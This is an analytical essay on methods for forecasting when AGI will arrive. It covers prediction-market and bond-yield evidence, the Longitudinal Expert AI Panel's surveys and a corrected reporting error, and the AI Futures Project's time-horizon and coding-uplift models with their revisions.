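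Real traders have more options than this. A Yes share pays as soon as the contract resolves, so if AGI arrived after four years, a trader would have given up only 7 cents of interest on the 42 cents. Traders can also sell early if the price moves their way. Both possibilities narrow the gap but don't close it, because an early sale depends on finding a buyer willing to tie up money.

An exchange can close the gap by paying interest on the money in open positions. If it pays the same 4%, a trader loses nothing by holding a share, so anyone who puts the probability above 42% should buy Yes and anyone who puts it lower should buy No. If it pays 3%, the trader still loses about 1% a year, which adds up to a gap of nine points, from about 37% to 46%. On Manifold, traders can't earn bank interest on their mana, but mana held in a bet on 2040 can't be used for a series of short-term bets.

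### Winnings that may be worthless

AGI might also change what money is worth, a problem that interest payments don't solve. Nobody could collect their winnings if AGI killed everyone, and an extra dollar would be useless if it made everyone rich enough to have whatever they wanted. After such large changes, the exchange might also have closed or be unable to pay.

Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the deadline, and that money will no longer matter in a third of the cases where it does. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AGI arrives in 60, and the trader can use the winnings in 40 of those. Money also matters in the 40 futures without AGI. Yes therefore wins in half of the 80 futures where money matters, so the trader should pay at most 50 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1, despite thinking AGI is 60% likely. If AGI always made money worthless, the trader should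 pay nothing for Yes, however likely AGI was.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general form of this result. When two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which money still has value. A perfectly efficient market in AGI contracts would therefore give the probability of AGI assuming that money still has value, which most readers would mistake for the unconditional probability.

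Prices can also overstate the probability of AGI. People who expect AGI to take their jobs might buy Yes shares as insurance, and pay more than the shares are worth on average, because they would need the money most if they lost their jobs. Both problems are much smaller for contracts on announcements, because an announcement does not itself cause a catastrophe or make people rich. A change of opinion doesn't either, so a trader who expects others to become more worried about AGI can buy Yes shares and sell them to those people long before AGI arrives.

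### The argument from interest rates

Very little money is at stake in AGI contracts, but government bonds trade in one of the world's largest and most active markets. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that bond prices already contain a forecast. It considers AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction, rather than AGI as such.

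Either prospect should raise long-term real interest rates, which are the returns on lending after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for that date at all. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula called the Ramsey rule, here with the risk of extinction added, gives the size of the effect:

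real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × g + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, a γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3% if growth is 2% and 31% if growth is 30%.

The interest rate on a thirty-year bond averages the yearly rates over its term. If everyone knew that 30% growth would start in twenty years, the yearly rate would be 31% for the last ten years, and the thirty-year rate would be about 12%. Uncertainty would change this result a lot.

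| Chance that 30% growth starts in 20 years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate rises so slowly at first because money from the bond is worth very little to people whom a boom has made extremely rich, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the futures without a boom. Replacing the boom with extinction barely changes the table's rates for 10% and 50%. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't *sure* of transformative AI within thirty years, but much weaker evidence that they don't see a 10% chance of it, because other influences on interest rates could easily hide the effect of that belief.

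Chow and colleagues also checked whether growth and interest rates are correlated in practice. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They concede that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. They found similar results with forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. None of those countries has ever had expected growth of 30%, so applying the relationship to AI extrapolates far beyond the data.

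In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses similar reasoning in an appendix and takes the first view, treating the low probability investors gave AGI as a useful guide. But the argument alone doesn't establish which view is right, because someone who already has good reasons to expect AGI soon can accept it and conclude that bonds are mispriced.

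Chow and colleagues think share prices are a poorer gauge than interest rates because expectations of advanced AI can push share prices up or down. Growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers the value of every company. Investors can also pay high prices for AI companies because they expect large profits, without expecting AI to transform the economy.

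### Replies to the argument

Some economists doubt that expected growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it can bring more of the goods people already have or entirely new ones. Someone who expects to own ten cars in 2045 has little reason to save, but someone who expects to be able to buy an extra fifty years of life has a very good reason to. Uncertainty can also lower rates, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, because people who don't know how AI will affect their income may save more as a precaution.

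Who receives the gains from AI may affect interest rates even more than how much the economy grows. Maresca (2025) modelled households that compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and found that this could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. A later paper by the same economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), used a different model and found the opposite: growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In such models, the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less and therefore want to save. If the direction of the effect depends on who owns which assets, a low interest rate is compatible with AGI arriving soon.

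### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates changed when news arrived, rather than what level they should have. They measured US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Bond yields fell on average around the releases of impressive new models, although they should have risen if investors had followed Chow and colleagues' reasoning. At some maturities the drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted about six weeks. It seems to have begun before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models. Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with results for randomly chosen dates in the same years. At many maturities, drops this large were rare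 enough on the random dates for the result to be statistically significant.

They also classified each release as good or bad news about AI progress, based on whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around it. The drop in yields was concentrated around the good news and didn't depend on any three releases. But yields didn't rise after the bad news, possibly because even those releases seem to have raised forecasters' expectations on other questions about AI.

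It is much harder to say what investors were thinking. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with a γ of 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Both would be strange reactions to good news about AI. Maresca's explanation fits better, because in it good news makes bond buyers expect a smaller share of the gains. Investors might also think that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

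The same finding has led to opposite conclusions. The first version of the study, from July 2025, covered only 15 releases, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". By the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors do take the possibility seriously, because their reactions to new models were too large to ignore. MIT Sloan mistakenly reported that bond prices had fallen. The study found that yields fell, which means prices rose.

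The choice of models may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated the exercise with open models, which anyone can download and run, and found that yields rose after their release but fell after the release of closed ones. That would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely. But Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two companies known for open models. Economists would have to agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields before anyone could use yields to estimate a date for AGI.

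## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly and directly, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how investors behave. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had held a forecasting tournament in 2022, launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to question its members about once a month for at least three years. In the spring of 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving this century.

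### Who is on the panel

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences. LEAP's organizers also included economists and policy researchers because they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They also recruited superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers for the first three surveys, or waves.

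| Group | Where the institute looked | People |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | highly cited authors, top-rated conference papers | 76 |
| AI industry staff | contributors to leading models, well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | authors on AI and technology, economics conferences on AI | 68 |
| Policy researchers | institutions that lead the debate on AI policy | 119 |
| Superforecasters | a list kept by the company Good Judgment | 60 |
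| General public | active participants in the institute's earlier online studies | 1,400 |

Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists, only 280, or 7%, had completed a survey by the end of the third wave. About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for these differences by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but the weighting barely changed the results. It can also correct only for traits that the institute recorded. If the experts who joined were more impressed by AI than colleagues of the same age and profession, the weighted results would still be too optimistic.

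Experts do much more work for LEAP than for AI Impacts. Each wave has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, while the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts also explain their answers in writing. They earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy, which the institute measures with proper scoring rules. The prizes address the complaint that survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong, at least for questions that resolve soon, but they can't do much to improve forecasts about 2050.

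A panel's main advantage is that it can show whether people have changed their minds. When a Metaculus median moves, it's often unclear whether forecasters revised their views or different people took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that questioning the same experts repeatedly may separate real changes of opinion from noise.

The institute made its first such comparison in Wave 8, when it repeated a question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On the question's scale, credit cards rate a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individual forecasts moved by less than a point. Panelists who had dropped out might have changed their forecasts differently,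 and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first two waves.

### The AGI question

LEAP began by avoiding the term AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes its preference for specific, testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips. But in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked for a date for AGI after all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

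- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

If an hour of a lawyer's work costs $100, the system can cost up to $500 for the same work. The human standard is performance in 2025, so it won't rise as professionals get better with the help of AI. The word "every" makes the definition strict, because a system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it couldn't do one obscure office job. A model that a company keeps for its own use wouldn't count either, however capable.

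A footnote in the same summary instead defines the arrival of AGI as the first year that an AI product on the market does better than the best human at nearly all non-physical work. The footnote replaces the 90th percentile with the best human, which is harder to beat, but it has no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation. It also leaves out the panel's role. The full question asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they will agree if they do.

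| Group | AGI before 2100 | 25% date, if it happens | 50% date, if it happens | 75% date, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | not given | 2047 | not given |

Under LEAP's usual method, each of the experts' quartiles is the median of the corresponding quartiles that individual experts gave. The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 therefore shows how unsure a typical expert is and does not include disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, this disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

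In those early waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did, but their AGI date is three years earlier than the experts' date. Both groups answered about four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem.

### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The experts' median forecast of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognizing AGI before 2100. The typical expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by any given year is about 0.8 times the conditional chance.

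| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That conditional chance is halfway between those for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. Reporting that LEAP's experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 is therefore seven or eight years too early. The superforecasters' answers imply a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median must also be later than the published one.

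This calculation is only approximate, and the straight line is the smaller problem. The 80% is the median of one set of answers and 2050 is the median of another, so they may come from different people. Suppose the panel had three members:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Eli | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Farah | 60% | 90% | 54% |
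| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 47.5%. The error would disappear if the panelists who were most confident of AGI also expected it soonest. That seems likely to be roughly true, so the late 2050s are a reasonable estimate, but confirming this would require the panelists' individual answers.

Even so, the date is surprisingly late compared with the 2047 that AI Impacts published for HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work and can cost five times as much as people, so it should come first. The later date may be partly because AI Impacts asked when HLMI would be feasible, while LEAP's question requires a product on sale and a majority of experts who accept it as AGI. The surveys also asked different experts,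 and AI Impacts' own results show how much a change in wording can move a date.

### The reasons panelists gave, and what the public expects

The experts' written reasons on another question help explain why their dates for AGI vary so much. In the second wave, in August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median forecast of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

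Experts with high forecasts mostly thought that steady improvements to existing language models would be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and proof-checking software. Many with low forecasts thought that such models only apply known techniques, and that the problems would need new concepts and perhaps a new kind of AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has largely settled this argument for mathematics in favor of the high forecasts, but it remains open for AGI, which also requires success in occupations where the work is harder to check.

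Some low forecasts reflected the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules rather than doubts about what AI could do. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several panelists thought the early deadlines were almost impossible to meet.

The institute also surveyed the public in Wave 8, but its summary gives no date for when the public expects AGI. The closest substitute is a question about time horizons, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Panelists forecast when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours on software tasks at an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

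The public would therefore probably put AGI later than the experts do, though a date for eight-hour programming tasks can't be converted into a date for AGI. Members of the public also expected less of AI on most questions in the first three waves. Their median forecast for the best score on a hard mathematics test by 2030 was 50%, compared with 75% for experts. Most of them had already taken part in demanding forecasting studies, so they aren't typical citizens, but the institute weights their answers to match the American population. Todd found in October 2026 that the public and superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress most, while AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

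### Letting a panel decide

LEAP's panel will itself resolve the AGI question by voting on whether AGI exists. The definition would be almost impossible to apply otherwise, because nobody is going to compare an AI system with the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation. A few hundred experts can instead judge from the available evidence. This method also takes the decision away from AI companies, which have commercial reasons to announce AGI early or late.

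The drawback is that panelists have to forecast a vote on whether AGI has arrived. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether or not it arrives. There is then an 81% chance that AGI arrives and the panel recognizes it, and a 1% chance that AGI doesn't arrive but the panel decides it has. The panelist should therefore answer 82%, which understates their confidence that AGI will arrive. The experts' median of 80% may similarly reflect some doubt about their colleagues' judgment.

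The vote may also come years after AGI arrives. Experts who looked at GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 disagreed about whether it was AGI, and a majority of the panel might take a long time to accept a system that truly qualified. LEAP's date for AGI would then be the year in which the typical panelist accepted it.

Turnover is a more basic problem. The experts in the first wave were 37 on average, so they would be about 62 in 2050 and 77 in 2065. By 2100 nearly all of them will be dead. If the institute still exists then, the voters will be people it hasn't chosen yet.

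Even for a short-range question, the panel's makeup can come to differ from the one the question describes. For a vote due in December 2030, the institute promised to recruit a substitute panel if LEAP's membership changed significantly. The substitute would match the makeup described in the question, with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. But among the 339 experts who took part in the first three waves, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. This difference arose within months, though it may not matter much because the professions gave similar forecasts.

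Panelists could also vote for whichever outcome would win them a prize. The institute plans to discourage this by rewarding voters based on how their answers compare with other panelists' answers, using formulas that make honesty the best strategy. In November 2025, it was still testing formulas to decide which one to use.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's best-known mistake concerned the vote due in 2030. In the first wave, the institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, it can at least match the best human minds, write prizewinning novels and do years of research in months or less. Robots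 can also fix the plumbing in any home.

The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each description in December 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025 and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that a share of votes is not a probability. Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, had already spotted the mistake. One panelist might think rapid progress is impossible, but expect 23% of the panel to be easily impressed and vote for it anyway. Another might give rapid progress a 25% chance, and expect 92% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't. The second panelist's expected share is 0.25 × 92%, which is also 23%. Both should answer 23% under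 the institute's scoring rule, although they disagree about whether rapid progress is possible.

Asking for the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" wouldn't have fixed this. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress had been rapid and 20% if it hadn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%, well above the expert's 23% for rapid progress itself.

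Nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% is probably a mixture of predicted votes and plain probabilities, and rewording the report can't separate them.

The institute's researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which would make forecasts of progress itself hard to score. Ezra Karger, who leads the project, added that if a stubborn expert would call progress rapid whatever happened, it's still useful to know how that expert thinks others will vote. But readers can't separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel when they have only one number. titotal proposed asking experts for both their own view and a forecast of the vote, and scoring only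 the forecast. That would have taken the panelists a few more minutes and shown the experts' own views, which readers wanted.

The institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the results.

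The correction doesn't address Bouchard's further objection that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. That scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who thought all three scenarios too optimistic could only choose the closest one, and such a high baseline may have made rapid progress seem more plausible. The institute could test this by giving half the panel a scenario in which AI hardly improves.

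## The AI Futures Project's model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, calculates a date from measurements of how fast AI is improving, rather than asking experts for one as LEAP does. In November 2026, the group's members concluded that an AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, whereas LEAP's experts had put AGI around 2050. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, an earlier attempt of this kind, used the human brain to estimate how much computing power training a human-level AI would take, then projected when somebody could afford that much.

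A calculated date still depends on opinion, because somebody has to choose the inputs, and several of them are guesses. But readers can see which guesses produced the date and how changing them would change it.

### Three milestones

The project forecasts several milestones instead of a single AGI milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder and TED-AI, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the researcher milestone that comes between them.

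| Milestone | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

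Of the project's milestones, TED-AI is the closest to AGI in the plain sense of matching humans on all intellectual tasks, and the project's own charts use "AGI" to mean TED-AI. TED-AI is a stricter standard, though, because it compares AI with top experts, and most people aren't top experts at anything. A system could therefore be AGI in the plain sense some time before it was TED-AI. SAR is much narrower. An AI could run a lab's research and still be a poor lawyer, so forecasting when SAR will arrive is different from forecasting AGI. The project expects TED-AI to follow fairly soon after SAR only because automated researchers would speed up the remaining work.

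The milestones are easier to reason about than to check, because no company is likely to lay off its engineers just to test whether it has an Automated Coder.

### From a time horizon to a date

The original version of the model starts from time horizons, the METR measure that LEAP's panelists also forecast. An AI model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because the model has to succeed more often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

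To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would amount to full automation of coding. Suppose it is one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the present 27 hours, so the horizon has to double 6.2 times. At 3.6 months per doubling this takes 22 months, which gives October 2028. The general formula is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

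The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and doubling times, always starting from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Sep 2027 | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Oct 2028 | Mar 2029 | Sep 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | Mar 2029 | Oct 2029 | Jun 2030 |

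The AI Futures Project sets its threshold on the 80% horizon, so its own calculation requires more doublings than the table's, but the table shows how the threshold and the doubling time affect the forecast. Tripling the threshold from one year to three adds less than six months at the fastest rate, because it takes only 1.6 more doublings. A longer doubling time delays the forecast date more when the threshold is further away.

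This makes the method fairly tolerant of errors in METR's measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

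The kind of task matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. At the current rate, horizons take almost 16 months to grow by a factor of 20. A company's engineers do both kinds of work, and nobody knows what horizon AI would need to replace them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) even doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

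The trend could also continue without leading to AGI. *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI can max out METR's tasks and similar benchmarks without being AGI, the fast doubling is temporary, or AGI is coming in the late 2020s. A forecaster can't determine which of these is true from the extrapolation alone.

### The shape of the curve

The table assumes that every doubling takes as long as the one before. The timelines model behind the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, also gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, that curve reaches the one-year threshold after about 17 months instead of 22. The doubling times (3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on) add up to only 36 months even if the series never ends, so the horizon would become infinite by November 2029,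 passing every threshold before then.

In June 2025, before writing about the error in LEAP's report, titotal published a long critique of the model. A central objection was that neither the data nor the arguments for the model's growth curve justified it. On that curve, AI soon reaches any time horizon almost regardless of how capable it is today.

There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. And if AI ever outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point. But this doesn't show that the doublings are already getting shorter, or by how much. Lifland and colleagues concede that people strongly disagree about which curve to use and that the choice can lead to "vastly different predictions". By August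 2026 they were giving more weight to a method that depends less on that choice.

### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

The newer method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the project extrapolates the uplift minus 1. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the model's authors, estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. By these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

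Engineers know what it would mean to work 20 times as fast, so this threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but nobody knows the present uplift. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees gave estimates that averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029 and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

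People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures. The same respondents expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 in March 2026. That growth is far slower than a doubling every five months.

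### Feedback and random sampling

These extrapolations leave out the most important part of the full model, which is that AI speeds up AI research. Better AI writes code faster, which lets a company run more experiments. Those experiments lead to better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable for the same computing power. Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends more on the ability to choose the right experiments ("research taste"), which AI also gradually takes over.

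The loop may not keep speeding up forever, because the easiest discoveries come first and even a company with unlimited AI researchers would have to wait for its experiments to run. In August the project also added to its model the time it takes to train a new AI with the latest algorithms, which lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast growth is.

The project gives each uncertain input a range of values, then runs the model many times, with new values picked at random for each run. The spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. For example, if the nine combinations in the time-horizon table were equally likely, the median would be March 2029, with a one-third chance of arrival by February 2028.

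Before publishing their forecasts, the authors adjust the model's output for what they think it leaves out. Brendan Halstead's version gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% because he thought the model's forecast was overconfident. The authors also choose different inputs. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, gave it a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070.

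### The revisions from 2025 to August 2026

The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. In the story, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

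In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 as the median, the year by which the authors thought AGI was more likely than not. Lifland gave the same explanation as the note in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His own median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, had been 2030, while the model gave December 2028.

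Their medians for the Automated Coder have since moved in both directions.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2, 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 16, 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project published later dates at the end of 2025 with a new version of its model, the AI Futures Model. The dates are later mainly because, in the new model, AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

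In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median about a year and a half earlier. He and his colleagues explained that METR had revised its measurements and that newer models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that cut alone would bring the date forward by more than six months. About a third of the revision could therefore have come from his changed judgment about the horizon required, rather than from faster growth in the horizon.

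In August, the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to time horizons in its forecasting. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the project's researchers acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

The August update also made clear that the forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. The project's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the authors had assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between the earlier and later forecasts may therefore reflect a change in what the authors were forecasting.

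### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the many predictions about 2025 in *AI 2027* with what happened. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a software test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
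| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | the curve on the published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |

The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

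The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is used for comparison. The published graph contained an error, and horizons had grown at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 model. The overall figure also depends on how the grades are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which is to their credit, but they were grading their own work, and they also had to estimate the outcome for the speed-up of AI research.

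If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. A good grade for 2025 is only weak evidence about that rise, because the predictions for 2025 mostly tested whether existing trends would continue, while the scenario's boldest claim is that AI will speed up its own development in 2027.

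### What METR found at Anthropic

Evidence about the feedback came in November 2026, after a small METR team had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

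Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This roughly follows from the two figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. It would put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February the speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind.

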